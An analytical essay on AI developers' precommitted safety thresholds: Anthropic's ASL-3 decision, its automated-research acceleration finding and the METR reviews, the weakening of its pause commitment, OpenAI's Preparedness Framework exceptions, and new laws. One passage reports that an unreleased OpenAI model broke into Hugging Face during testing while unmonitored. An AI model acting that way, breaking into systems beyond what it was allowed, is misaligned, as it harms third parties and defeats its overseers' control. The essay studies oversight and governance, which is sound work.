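In May 2025, Anthropic introduced stronger safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), for Claude Opus 4 without having determined whether the model had crossed the capability threshold. Anthropic explained that it had ruled this out for earlier models but could no longer do so.

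The safeguards included access controls, classifiers (programs that screen conversations for dangerous content), rewards for people who report ways around the protections, and security against theft of the model. On May 14, days before it activated the safeguards, Anthropic had narrowed the security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders, such as employees with the skill to steal a model. The company argued that the main biological threat came from large numbers of outsiders getting past the protections, and that few employees could steal a model. This argument is based on the threat model, so the change may have been rational updating. But it came when a weaker standard was most convenient, and nobody can tell from the date alone whether the threat assessment or convenience mattered more.

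Acting without a finding that the model had crossed the threshold made sense because the response had only small drawbacks. Anthropic could still sell Claude Opus 4, though the classifiers would presumably block some harmless questions. Under the formula for the best threshold, weak evidence is enough to justify an alarm when the response does little harm. If the policy had required Anthropic to withdraw the model, the people interpreting the same ambiguous tests would have been under much more pressure.

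This approach makes it hard to learn whether the threshold was in the right place. If no attack follows, the safeguards may have worked, or the model may never have been capable enough to need them. Once the safeguards are on, the company also has less reason to pay for another slow trial to find out.

### Automated research: what counts as doubling

Anthropic has a separate threshold for AI that automates research, including research on AI itself. It worries that models could speed up the work of building better models, which would then speed it up further. This process, known as recursive self-improvement, could bring all the other dangers before anyone has prepared for them.

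The July 2026 policy gives two ways to meet the threshold. Anthropic's models could become able to replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. Or the pace of AI progress could accelerate dramatically for reasons that probably relate to automation. The dispute in the autumn of 2026 was about acceleration, which Anthropic defines by these conditions:

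- Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities as a whole to improve at double the rate it would expect without significant help from AI.
- The rate is also double the fastest it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models.
- It is plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to causes such as more staff or more computing power.
- If the trend continues, it seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

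Doubling the rate of progress means making as much progress in one year as the old rate would give in two. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms three times as efficient, which together are worth a ninefold increase in computing power. Two such years are worth an 81-fold increase (9 × 9), so a company progressing at double the rate would make an 81-fold gain in one year, rather than an 18-fold gain.

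The threshold depends on the overall pace of progress, so a large contribution from AI isn't enough to meet it. Suppose AI tools doubled the pace at Anthropic while the growing difficulty of finding good ideas halved it. Progress would continue at the old rate, and the company would not have met the threshold, even though it would be moving at half that speed without AI. Anthropic reasons that such a steady trend might continue, while the threshold is meant to detect the start of runaway progress. It also acknowledges that the threshold has been difficult to define in measurable terms.

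To apply the threshold of two, Anthropic still has to choose how to measure capability, which models to include and which past period counts as normal. The word "expects" allows it to act before the evidence is in, but only by relying on a forecast. Automation only has to be a "plausible" cause, which is a low bar compared with the "seems likely" required for predicting further acceleration.

### Just under two

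Anthropic argued in its February 2026 risk report that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research. It relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the argument in May and objected that the survey was small, that the answer options were too coarse, and that people are bad at this kind of estimate. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

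METR would probably have rejected the conclusion based on the report's evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because of evidence from after the model's release, including its own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field. The lack of reports is itself a record of nothing happening, but METR also had tests that could have had a different result.

Anthropic applied the new definition of acceleration in its *Risk Report* (August 2026). According to Zinner's newsletter article *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), the public version put the acceleration suggested by leading indicators, signs that appear before finished models show the gain, at "less than a factor of 2". Anthropic was fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused the speedup in 2025, but thought its models had become a key reason the faster pace continued. Benzinga's *Anthropic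 Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) adds that Claude was by then writing a large majority of the code for the company's products and internal systems.

The private version was less reassuring. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that it gave a central estimate just below two, which was more likely too high than too low, but that exceeding two overall still seemed plausible. METR read that version and calculated that one of the leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. It thought "roughly two" would have informed the public better than "less than two".

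METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 5, 2026) agrees that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that the company had already crossed its threshold by then. Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward thinking it had not.

An estimate of 1.97 is only 1.5 percent below the threshold of 2, a gap much smaller than the uncertainty in any measurement of this kind. Suppose the estimate has a standard error of 0.3, which is an invented but realistic figure. Ignoring any other information, there is then a 46 percent chance that the true value is 2 or more. A company that declares the threshold met only when that seems more likely than not would not declare it met at 1.97. A company that treats the threshold as met unless it is 95 percent sure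 the true value is lower would declare it met at any estimate above about 1.5.

For Claude Opus 4 in 2025, Anthropic used the more cautious kind of rule, under which being unable to rule out the danger was reason enough for stronger safeguards. Under the 2026 policy, it considers the automated-research threshold met if it *determines* that the conditions hold. If Anthropic had applied the 2025 standard of proof to its August estimate, it would almost certainly have had to treat the threshold as crossed. The policy specified the number two but not how sure Anthropic had to be.

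### How much the analysis changes the answer

METR published a wider study on the same day. From August 12 to October 29, its researchers examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees, but did not try the unreleased models themselves. Most of the team concluded that by October Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the pace were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

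Part of their evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines results from many tests. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) and Brinsa describe how much the result varied with the analysis. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the lower estimate that Anthropic had published before the calculation included the newest internal models.

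| Measurement | Pace relative to the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| One leading indicator in the private August report, as METR calculated it | 1.97 |
| Capability index before the newest internal models | about 1.7 |
| Capability index in METR's main analysis | 1.9 (range 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Same index under other assumptions about task difficulty | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Same index with other developers' models included | 1.4 |
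| Overall judgment of most of METR's team, October 2026 | about 2 |

METR considered most alternative assumptions about task difficulty roughly as consistent with the data as its main analysis, so an evaluator could report 1.1 or 2.9 without making an obvious mistake. If Anthropic had named one index, one set of models and one method in July, the result might have been wrong, but nobody could have chosen among the possible results after seeing them.

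The choice of baseline matters just as much. Anthropic's rule requires comparing recent progress with the company's fastest extended period of progress before AI contributed much. METR used March 2024 to October 2025 as its baseline, and noted that part of the time before late 2025 had been relatively slow for Anthropic. A slow baseline makes later progress look faster, so a ratio of 1.9 against METR's baseline could be lower against Anthropic's.

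METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the speedup. It attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration in October to AI assistance, but stressed that this estimate was subjective. Even half that share would probably count as "plausibly substantial", so the automation condition was unlikely to determine whether the threshold had been crossed.

In informal polls, employees gave a far larger number, estimating on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. It also measures how fast employees work rather than overall progress, and faster work may not speed up progress as much because experiments can fail or have to wait for computing power. The two figures may still be compatible. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimates that researchers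 would have to work roughly ten times as fast to double overall progress, because progress depends on more than labor.

Cotra works at METR but took no part in the study and did not see the unredacted version. On November 6, she concluded from the public report and the policy's wording that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. This doesn't contradict the researchers who leaned toward thinking it had not been crossed as of July, because she was judging progress up to October.

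Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to protect information that could help other developers move faster. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, is one of the two people who decide whether the company has crossed the threshold. According to Brinsa, he wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research. He acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

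### Met on expectation

While METR was finishing its study, Anthropic was preparing to go public, which required it to file a prospectus describing the risks of its business. Zinner compares three versions of the passage about AI research. In the October 26 filing, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On November 2, the company added that this had already occurred and disclosed that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

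On November 10, nine days before its shares began trading, Anthropic declared that the threshold had been met. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than what it had observed from current ones. The new version also dropped a sentence saying Anthropic had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

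The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated November 9, describes the model's abilities and risks. In it, Anthropic concludes that the model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain", and that it did not seem close to replacing the company's researchers. The two documents are compatible because the system card assesses a single model, while the other document looks at the pace across models, including ones that don't exist yet.

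A company has a strong reason to act on forecasts, because test scores show an acceleration only after the research behind it has taken place. Waiting for the scores would make false alarms less likely, but the company would always act late. However, a forecast is harder to check than a score. METR listed forecasts for future models among the material it could not share, and the filing doesn't identify the models, the expected speedup or the date. Readers therefore can't tell how much evidence it took for Anthropic to sound its own alarm.

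### What followed

The policy lists measures that Anthropic plans to take at this threshold, including ambitious research on security and systematic checks of how its models behave. Anthropic also plans to log all critical AI development work and have AI search the logs for threats from employees and from the models. Several of these measures are goals with no fixed date. In the November 10 filing, the company had met the threshold but was still "evaluating the implications" and had not publicly settled on a response.

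Some of the policy's firmer duties depend on a finding about a particular model. Under the policy, a model is "highly capable" if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the automated-research threshold. A risk report that covers such a model must go to an outside reviewer if redactions prevent readers from judging the risk. A finding about the company's overall pace that names no current model may not trigger that requirement. Anthropic has had outside reviews without being required to, but the requirement still depends on its decision to classify a model as highly capable.

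The policy's promises to delay development are narrower still. Anthropic commits to delay if it has built or will soon build a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, or if all competitors with such models have stronger protections than its own. The current version omits Anthropic's earlier promise not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, whatever competitors did.

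On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and longer if safety work had not progressed enough, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). The company also paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up with development, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026).

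*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic was moving more than 100 employees from the teams that build models to safety and security work, on top of dozens already moved. Amodei proposed that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help develop the next one, and Anthropic will try a 14-day wait.

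The public explanations don't support reading all this as the response to the November 10 finding. Amodei said publicly that no specific incident or concern had prompted the delay, and that Anthropic wanted to hold itself to a higher standard of safety. In the introduction to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he presents the company's actions as first voluntary steps toward laws he would like to see, including limits on recursive self-improvement. Neither Ortutay nor Nolan reports that he tied the delay to the threshold, and the policy's list of planned measures for the threshold doesn't include a delay. The company's actions address the same danger as the finding and came 20 days after it, but that only makes a connection possible.

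The announcement also gives some reason to doubt that delay is always expensive for a company, since Anthropic's shares closed almost 16 percent higher that day. But a single day's price can move for many reasons, and six weeks is short compared with the delay a serious finding might require. Amodei called the six-week delay substantial, though, because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

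### Did the threshold work?

Fixing the threshold in advance arguably helped. Because Anthropic had written "double" in its policy, METR could recalculate the company's estimate and object to the phrase "less than two". Without a written threshold, the August report could have described research as significantly faster, and nobody could have argued that a line had been crossed. There would also have been no determination to disclose in the November filing. Anthropic also declared the threshold met while its assessment of its newest released model was still negative. One would not expect that from a company stretching the rules to avoid an alarm.

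The share offering may deserve part of the credit. Investors can sue over a misleading prospectus, so lawyers had reason to insist that the company disclose what it believed about a risk this large. The filing may also have set a deadline for deciding whether the threshold had been crossed. A privately held company with the same policy might have said nothing until its next risk report, which could have come as late as February 2027.

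The opposing case is that the threshold failed when it had to be measured. In August Anthropic's private estimate was just below two, and the company thought it plausible that the true figure was higher, but the public read only that it was below two. By then the policy already allowed a finding based on expectation. If METR's suspicion about July 15 is right, the alarm came 118 days late. At double the old pace, that is enough time for progress that would previously have taken nearly eight months. The eventual finding named no model, and outsiders could identify no response to it.

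The written threshold made the disclosure more likely, but it worked poorly as a tripwire because Anthropic had left the measurement, the standard of proof and much of the response open. Whether the delay also reflected a drifting standard depends on when Anthropic's forecasts changed. If, in August, Anthropic already expected doubling, it required more evidence than its own rule did. If the expectation came from models it trained in the autumn, the finding may have been nearly on time. Anthropic has not published the dates of those forecasts, which would largely settle the question.

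## What holds a threshold in place and how it gives way

Anthropic revised its threshold for automated research three times between February and July 2026, and its own board can approve such changes. The fourth and last part of a precommitted alarm is a barrier that makes such changes difficult. Economists and political theorists have studied these barriers for decades, though most were concerned with temptation rather than drift.

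### Binding oneself and binding others

The standard example of binding oneself is Ulysses, who wanted to hear the Sirens without steering onto the rocks. He had his crew plug their ears, tie him to the mast and ignore any order to untie him. In *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), the political theorist Jon Elster defined binding oneself as making one decision now to raise the probability of carrying out another later. The first decision must also set something in motion in the outside world. By this definition, a nurse binds herself to an oxygen limit if she asks an engineer to lock the setting, but not if she only resolves in the morning to leave it alone.

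Elster later doubted that the idea of self-binding applies neatly to groups. In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), he argued that people who write constitutions are often trying to bind others, such as their successors or rivals. Similarly, the safety staff who draft a company's alarm threshold mostly restrict the teams that build and sell the product. Executives who can amend the threshold are in a different position, because it binds them but they can also loosen it.

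In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Thomas Schelling showed that a bargainer can gain by giving up the ability to retreat, because the other side then has to adapt. This works only if the other side knows about the commitment and believes it, so a secret alarm threshold can't influence a competitor. A company that promises to stop if its rivals do gives them at least some reason to stop, but a promise to stop whatever happens gives them none.

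### Rules, exceptions and ceilings

Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott found a problem that arises even when the person in charge is sensible and well-meaning. One example in their *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) is a flood plain where nobody should build. The government would prefer to build no dams and have people live elsewhere. But once there are houses on the plain, protecting them becomes the best choice. People foresee this, so they build the houses and the government builds the dams. By making the best decision at every stage, the government ends up with a worse result than if it had been unable to change its mind.

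An alarm that somebody will reconsider when it sounds has the same weakness. Suppose a product team expects managers to relax the threshold if safeguards aren't ready. The team puts off the safeguards, and when the alarm sounds, building them would take so long that relaxing the threshold really does look best. If the team had believed the threshold would hold, it would have built the safeguards earlier, and the threshold might never have delayed anything.

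Rigid rules do badly in emergencies that nobody foresaw. Susanne Lohmann's *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy* (1992) models a government that hands control of inflation to an independent central banker but can overrule the banker if it accepts a penalty. She showed that the best penalty is above zero but finite. It is large enough to deter the government from overruling in ordinary times. In an extreme crisis, overruling would be worth the penalty, so the banker gives way just enough to prevent it. This suggests that an alarm threshold should have an escape clause that is unpleasant to use. Such a clause may influence decisions even if nobody ever invokes it.

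Manuel Amador, Iván Werning and George-Marios Angeletos studied how much freedom a rule should leave when nobody can verify the reasons for an exception. *Commitment vs. Flexibility* (2006) models a person who wants to save but will be tempted to spend, and who will sometimes have a real need for money that only he can see. They proved that the best rule always includes a minimum level of saving. Under a condition on how the needs are distributed, the best rule is that minimum alone, with free choice above it. The equivalent for an alarm is a ceiling on the threshold. Watchers may sound the alarm on less evidence, but may never require more. Hospitals already do this when they let a worried nurse call the emergency team for a patient whose readings are normal.

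Letting a watcher loosen her threshold can do more harm than good even if she rarely misuses that freedom. The watcher from the earlier calculations has a d′ of 2, and a miss is as bad as 1,000 false alarms. Suppose danger is present in 1 percent of ordinary periods, but one period in ten is ten times safer for a reason only she can see. Her best threshold is −0.156 in ordinary periods and about 1 in safer ones. Counting a false alarm as 1, raising the threshold to 1 reduces expected harm by 0.26 in each safer period but increases it by 1.03 in each ordinary period. Allowing her to raise it therefore reduces harm overall only if she misuses the permission in fewer than about 3 percent of ordinary periods.

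A penalty for loosening the threshold can help her choose when to do it. Suppose she is tempted, meaning that a false alarm feels ten times as bad to her as it really is. Loosening to 1 then seems to save 3.9 in a safer period and 2.6 in an ordinary one, so a personal penalty of 3, perhaps an awkward meeting with her boss, would lead her to loosen only in the safer period, as she should. The penalty has to fall on her alone, because if it did 3 units of harm to everyone, it would waste far more than the 0.26 it saved.

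### When the watcher has sincerely changed her mind

That penalty stops working if her beliefs drift as well. Suppose a long quiet stretch convinces her that danger is ten times rarer than it is. Loosening in an ordinary period now seems to save 3.9, so she accepts the penalty and loosens. A larger penalty might stop her, but whoever sets it would have to guess how far her beliefs will move.

Ulysses had himself tied to the mast because he knew the Sirens' singing would make him want the wrong thing. A watcher whose standard of alarm drifts doesn't foresee the change. When her standard moves, it feels to her like learning, and she thinks the people who set the old threshold knew less than she does. She may not think of binding herself to a threshold, so someone has to do it for her before the watch begins.

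Other parts of the theory carry over better. A ceiling works the same way whether the watcher is tempted or mistaken. Kydland and Prescott's argument requires only that people anticipate what the decision-maker will do, not that the decision-maker is weak-willed. Putting someone else in charge of the threshold also helps, provided that person hasn't lived through the same quiet months. If a supervisor reads a weekly list of false alarms, their standards could drift along with those of the staff who answer them.

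However, any barrier to changing a threshold hinders rational updating as much as drift, just as the ropes would have held Ulysses even if the Sirens had turned out to be harmless.

### From private resolve to automatic response

Private resolve is the weakest way to keep a threshold fixed. If the threshold moves, nobody else will know, and the watcher may not either.

Publishing a threshold lets other people hold the publisher to it. METR could object to Anthropic's phrase "less than a factor of 2" because Anthropic had published the number two. But publication constrains the publisher only if someone checks and the publisher minds being caught. The publisher can also issue a new version that changes the threshold instead of breaking it.

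A threshold is harder to change on a bad day if someone else holds it. Schelling described a clinic in Denver where people addicted to cocaine could write a letter confessing their drug use. A doctor might address his to the board that licensed him. The clinic kept the letter, tested the patient at random and mailed the letter if a test found cocaine. The arrangement was strong because the clinic did its own testing, whereas a holder who relies on the bound person for information can enforce only what that person reports. People may also evade a threshold without changing it. For example, nurses who need a doctor's order to change an alarm limit can ignore the alarm without one.

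A legal duty to honor a threshold lets an outside regulator punish violations. It can still fail if the regulator can't see the evidence, if the fine is small compared with the cost of complying, or if the law only requires a company to follow a rule that the company wrote and can change.

When crossing a threshold triggers the response automatically, nobody has to decide on the day whether to act. The system in Seoul that alerts the emergency team works this way, and so do the circuit breakers that halt trading on stock exchanges when prices fall too far. China introduced a circuit breaker on January 4, 2016. A 5 percent fall in the main share index stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7 percent fall closed the market for the day. It closed the market on its first day and again on January 7, when trading lasted less than half an hour. Many observers thought it had made the panic worse,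 because investors rushed to sell before the halt. The circuit breaker had worked as designed, but regulators could still turn it off, and they suspended it on the evening of January 7, after four days of trading.

Automation also needs something a machine can measure, such as a share index, whose value everyone accepts. But people have to argue about whether an AI model "significantly" helps an amateur build a weapon.

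### Pilots who land anyway

Airlines have had a fixed, published and measurable threshold for abandoning a landing for decades. The Flight Safety Foundation, a nonprofit, published criteria in 2000 under which an approach is stable if the aircraft is on the correct path and ready to land, is descending no faster than 1,000 feet per minute, and is no more than 20 knots above its reference landing speed. The approach must be stable by 1,000 feet above the airport in cloud or 500 feet in clear weather. If it isn't, the crew must go around, which means breaking off the landing, climbing away and trying again. Flight recorders capture most of these figures, so an airline can check later which crews complied.

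Very few crews follow the rule to go around when an approach is unstable. In the 2017 final report of its Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project, the Flight Safety Foundation estimated that about 3 percent of unstable approaches end in a go-around. Roughly 3.5 to 4 percent of all approaches are unstable. At the upper figure, 10,000 approaches would include 400 unstable ones, and pilots would land from about 388 of them. The foundation had also studied 16 years of accidents in which aircraft ran off the runway, and judged that going around could have prevented 83 percent of them.

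The Presage Group, a consulting firm, surveyed more than 2,300 pilots and compared those who had continued an unstable approach with those who had gone around. Pilots who had continued remembered the situation as less risky and had discussed it less with the other pilot. They were more likely to find their company's criteria unrealistic, and they expected little reaction from managers. The pilots were recalling flights that had ended safely, which probably made the risk seem smaller than it had felt at the time.

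Going around has risks of its own. Pilots do it rarely and often unexpectedly, and the foundation reports that about one go-around in ten had a potentially hazardous outcome, such as exceeding the aircraft's limits. A pilot at 500 feet who is slightly too fast may think that landing is safer, and nearly every previous landing like it will have supported that belief. Some of the noncompliance may therefore be drift and some good judgment, but the compliance rate can't be used to separate them because it would be 3 percent either way.

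The foundation wanted managers to follow up when crews ignored the rule, but it also proposed redrawing the criteria so that crews would find them realistic. Checks higher up would prompt crews to correct the approach, and the point of compulsory go-around would move closer to the runway. The argument for this change is that a threshold offers no protection if nobody obeys it, and disobeying it may teach pilots to disregard other rules. The argument against it is that the official standard would move toward wherever practice had already drifted. To decide, an airline would need to know how often an approach that is unstable at 1,000 feet but settles down later ends badly. Flight recorders can supply that evidence because there are millions of landings to draw on.

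### The promise to pause

AI developers have attached much larger responses to their thresholds, based on far less evidence. The idea behind their policies came partly from Karnofsky, who developed it with METR in 2023. His *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) says the first goal was to create "forcing functions" that would make companies work urgently on safeguards. A company would state in advance that training a model with certain abilities was unsafe without certain protections. This applies the flood-plain argument, since the prospect of having to stop would lead the company to build the protections.

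Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023. It specified the safeguards required at each capability level, and the company committed to pause development and deployment if its models reached a level before those safeguards were in place. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* still opened by describing the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate protection.

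The commitment always had an escape clause, and Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, trace how it widened. In 2023, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. From October 2024, it could do so if another developer had passed, or would soon pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic said it would then press the United States government to act. The clause was in a footnote, so many readers presumably missed it.

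| Date of version | If required safeguards are not ready | Exception |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Pause development and deployment | An extreme emergency |
| October 2024 | Same | A rival reaches the threshold without equivalent safeguards |
| February 2026 | Delay only in listed situations that depend on competitors | None needed |
| April 2026 onward | Same, but Anthropic may also consider pausing in other situations | None needed |

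Lohmann's escape clause is for shocks too extreme to plan for, as was Anthropic's 2023 clause. The 2024 clause covered something that could easily happen in ordinary business, since several companies were building similar models and none had agreed to match Anthropic's safeguards. It also released the company from its promise when competition was strong, which is when pausing would be most expensive and the temptation to continue greatest.

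Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on February 24, dropped the commitment to pause and separated the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Protection against model theft by a powerful state's hackers had been a future requirement for Anthropic and became an industry-wide recommendation. The company kept its existing safeguards and promised to maintain those for chemical and biological weapons whatever competitors did. It also redefined some of the thresholds. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic used to start from strong future safeguards that it could weaken if rivals lagged, and now starts from weaker ones that it will strengthen if rivals strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead.

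The version now in force, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), keeps this structure. The promise to delay when Anthropic is ahead lasts only while the company believes it has a significant lead. If a rival has a markedly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar expense, Anthropic also commits to make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay anything in the meantime.

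These promises apply only if Anthropic has "clear" or "strong" evidence about its competitors, and the company acknowledges that it often won't have enough information. When the company is in doubt, therefore, the promises tend not to bind it. In May 2025, by contrast, doubt about Claude Opus 4 was enough to require stronger safeguards.

### Why Anthropic changed it

Anthropic argues that parts of the old policy worked. Having to meet its own standard pushed it to develop better classifiers for dangerous content, and within months OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks. The company had also hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and competitors to act, but this mostly failed. Its tests were too ambiguous to make a convincing public case, and the political climate had turned against regulation.

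Some of the later safeguards also looked impossible for one company to build. Anthropic cites a report in which RAND, a research organization, found that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined its future safeguards loosely enough to be sure of meeting them, but it decided that this would defeat the purpose.

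Anthropic's central argument is that if one developer pauses while others continue, the least careful companies set the pace, and the developer that paused loses its ability to do safety research and influence the field. Anthropic adds that this situation had not yet arisen but seemed likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic argued that a pause would achieve less and have greater downsides than it had hoped, not that two and a half quiet years had made the danger look smaller. So this was not criterion drift through uneventful experience, and it could count as rational updating. But the 2024 escape clause shows that Anthropic had foreseen competition before 2026. The clause would have let it keep the promise until a rival actually forced a decision. By changing the policy beforehand, Anthropic avoided a public emergency and the embarrassment that would have discouraged it from using the clause.

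Another reason for the change is that a lighter obligation may lead a company to measure more honestly. Williams and Freund note that a company has an incentive not to declare a threshold crossed when crossing it triggers a very expensive response. Nine months later, Anthropic did declare that its automated-research threshold had been met, though the share offering gave it a separate reason to do so.

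### A mixed verdict and a broken promise

Williams and Freund published their assessment on the blog of GovAI, an AI governance research organization. At first they disliked the new policy, mainly because dropping the pause makes Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would also have sent a believable signal to the rest of the world. A report that the risk is unacceptable, with a justification for deploying anyway, won't have the same effect.

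They became more positive after comparing the alternatives. Anthropic could have kept the commitment and paused, which it believed would make it fall behind. It could have kept the commitment and used the escape clause, which would have encouraged it to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. Or it could admit that it wouldn't pause alone and offer something else. They prefer the last option because they had thought a pause unlikely anyway, and because they value the new risk reports and the published list of safety goals, which Anthropic calls its Frontier Safety Roadmap. They still object that the company sets its own goals and judges its own progress, and they worry that competitors will weaken their own promises without adding any transparency.

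The roadmap gives some evidence of what a nonbinding public goal can do. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of building an internal method for finding ways around its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. The method had to do at least as well as all the outsiders the company pays for such discoveries. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company met the goal on October 6, almost three months early. But Anthropic had chosen a goal it was moderately confident of reaching, and it graded the result itself. Meeting such a goal is weak evidence of what the company would do if a goal required it to stop selling a product.

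Other critics were harsher. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz writes that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. The underlying charge is that a promise is not a commitment if its maker can rewrite it. If Anthropic pauses only when its leaders think pausing is wise, then their opinion was always the real condition for a pause, and the published threshold was a prediction of what they would think.

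Defenders of the change reply that Anthropic always said the policy would evolve, and that a new kind of rule should be expected to change a great deal. In *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), Karnofsky had suggested escape clauses for early voluntary commitments. But he also accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it was binding itself. People who joined or supported the company because of that impression can't undo those decisions. The loss of trust could also weaken later thresholds, because by Schelling's argument a commitment has no effect on people who don't believe it.

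The critics are right about the commitment to pause. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trust cannot veto the wording, no outsider has to agree, and Anthropic may publish a new version on the day it takes effect. Someone who wanted to stop Anthropic from dropping the commitment could only complain. Still, the old policy did bind Anthropic to some extent by Elster's definition, since it seems to have made Anthropic more likely to build its safeguards on time, even if it did little to make a pause more likely.

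The delay Anthropic announced in November 2026 shows that a company can hold back without having promised to. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Amodei's explanation that Anthropic had paused general releases because its misuse classifiers were not yet good enough for more capable models. Anthropic had also restricted its own staff's use of one model while it strengthened monitoring. This supports the view that the old commitment was less necessary than its admirers believed, although Anthropic chose the standard itself and can decide when it has been met.

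Amodei also writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely. He doesn't say what evidence would lead him to believe this, so he has stated an intention without setting a threshold. He wants a firmer rule for the industry as a whole. Johnson reports that he favors blocking the training and deployment of new models until the matching safeguards exist, and that he suggests Congress could let a federal center for AI standards decide when a pause is warranted. This would restore much of the 2023 commitment, but with legal force and a separate body in charge of it.

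### OpenAI's exception

OpenAI attached more conditions to its own exception. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, a model with "High" capability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement must have adequate safeguards before release. A model with "Critical" capability needs them during development as well. If another developer builds or releases such a model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in that area, but only if it

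- rigorously confirms that this has happened,
- judges that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm,
- acknowledges the change publicly, and
- keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and shares information to support that claim.

Having to acknowledge the exception publicly discourages OpenAI from using it, as Lohmann would recommend, and the last condition sets a minimum level of protection. But that minimum depends on the least careful competitor. If a rival has almost no safeguards, OpenAI could remove most of its own and still be more protective. The test of overall risk also becomes easier to pass as other companies behave worse, because a second dangerous model adds little risk if anyone who would misuse it can already use the first. OpenAI's own leadership makes these judgments, advised by a group of the company's safety leaders,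 according to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025).

The framework also set a less noticed expectation that OpenAI would update it before any model reached the Critical level. On August 18, 2026, the company announced that it was rewriting the framework, after concluding that its Astra model might have reached that level in cybersecurity and after one of its unreleased models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during testing. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra met the Critical threshold. The link it gave for the framework OpenAI had applied led to the company's April 2025 announcement, so Astra seems to have reached the threshold before the framework was updated.

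Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI responded by pausing about two weeks of training, putting its largest training run on hold and requiring new monitoring that uses roughly 20 percent extra computing power. OpenAI had not monitored the model that broke into Hugging Face because it had underestimated what the model could do. Making a threshold hard to change does not help in such a case, because nobody is checking the model against the threshold.

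### What the law now requires

Legislators have written parts of these voluntary policies into law. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish and follow a framework that explains, among other things, how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic capabilities. A company that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation. The company still sets the thresholds and decides what happens when a model crosses one, so the state can enforce these commitments but the company can still change them.

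New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

European rules come closest to the old promise to pause. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce severe risks, and companies can show they comply by signing the code of practice. Signatories, who include Anthropic and OpenAI, commit not to proceed with a model whose risk exceeds the level they chose as acceptable, and must explain any change in that level to the European Commission's AI Office. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to restrict a model's sale and fine its developer up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15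 million, whichever is higher. For a large company, that is a much stronger deterrent than $1 million.

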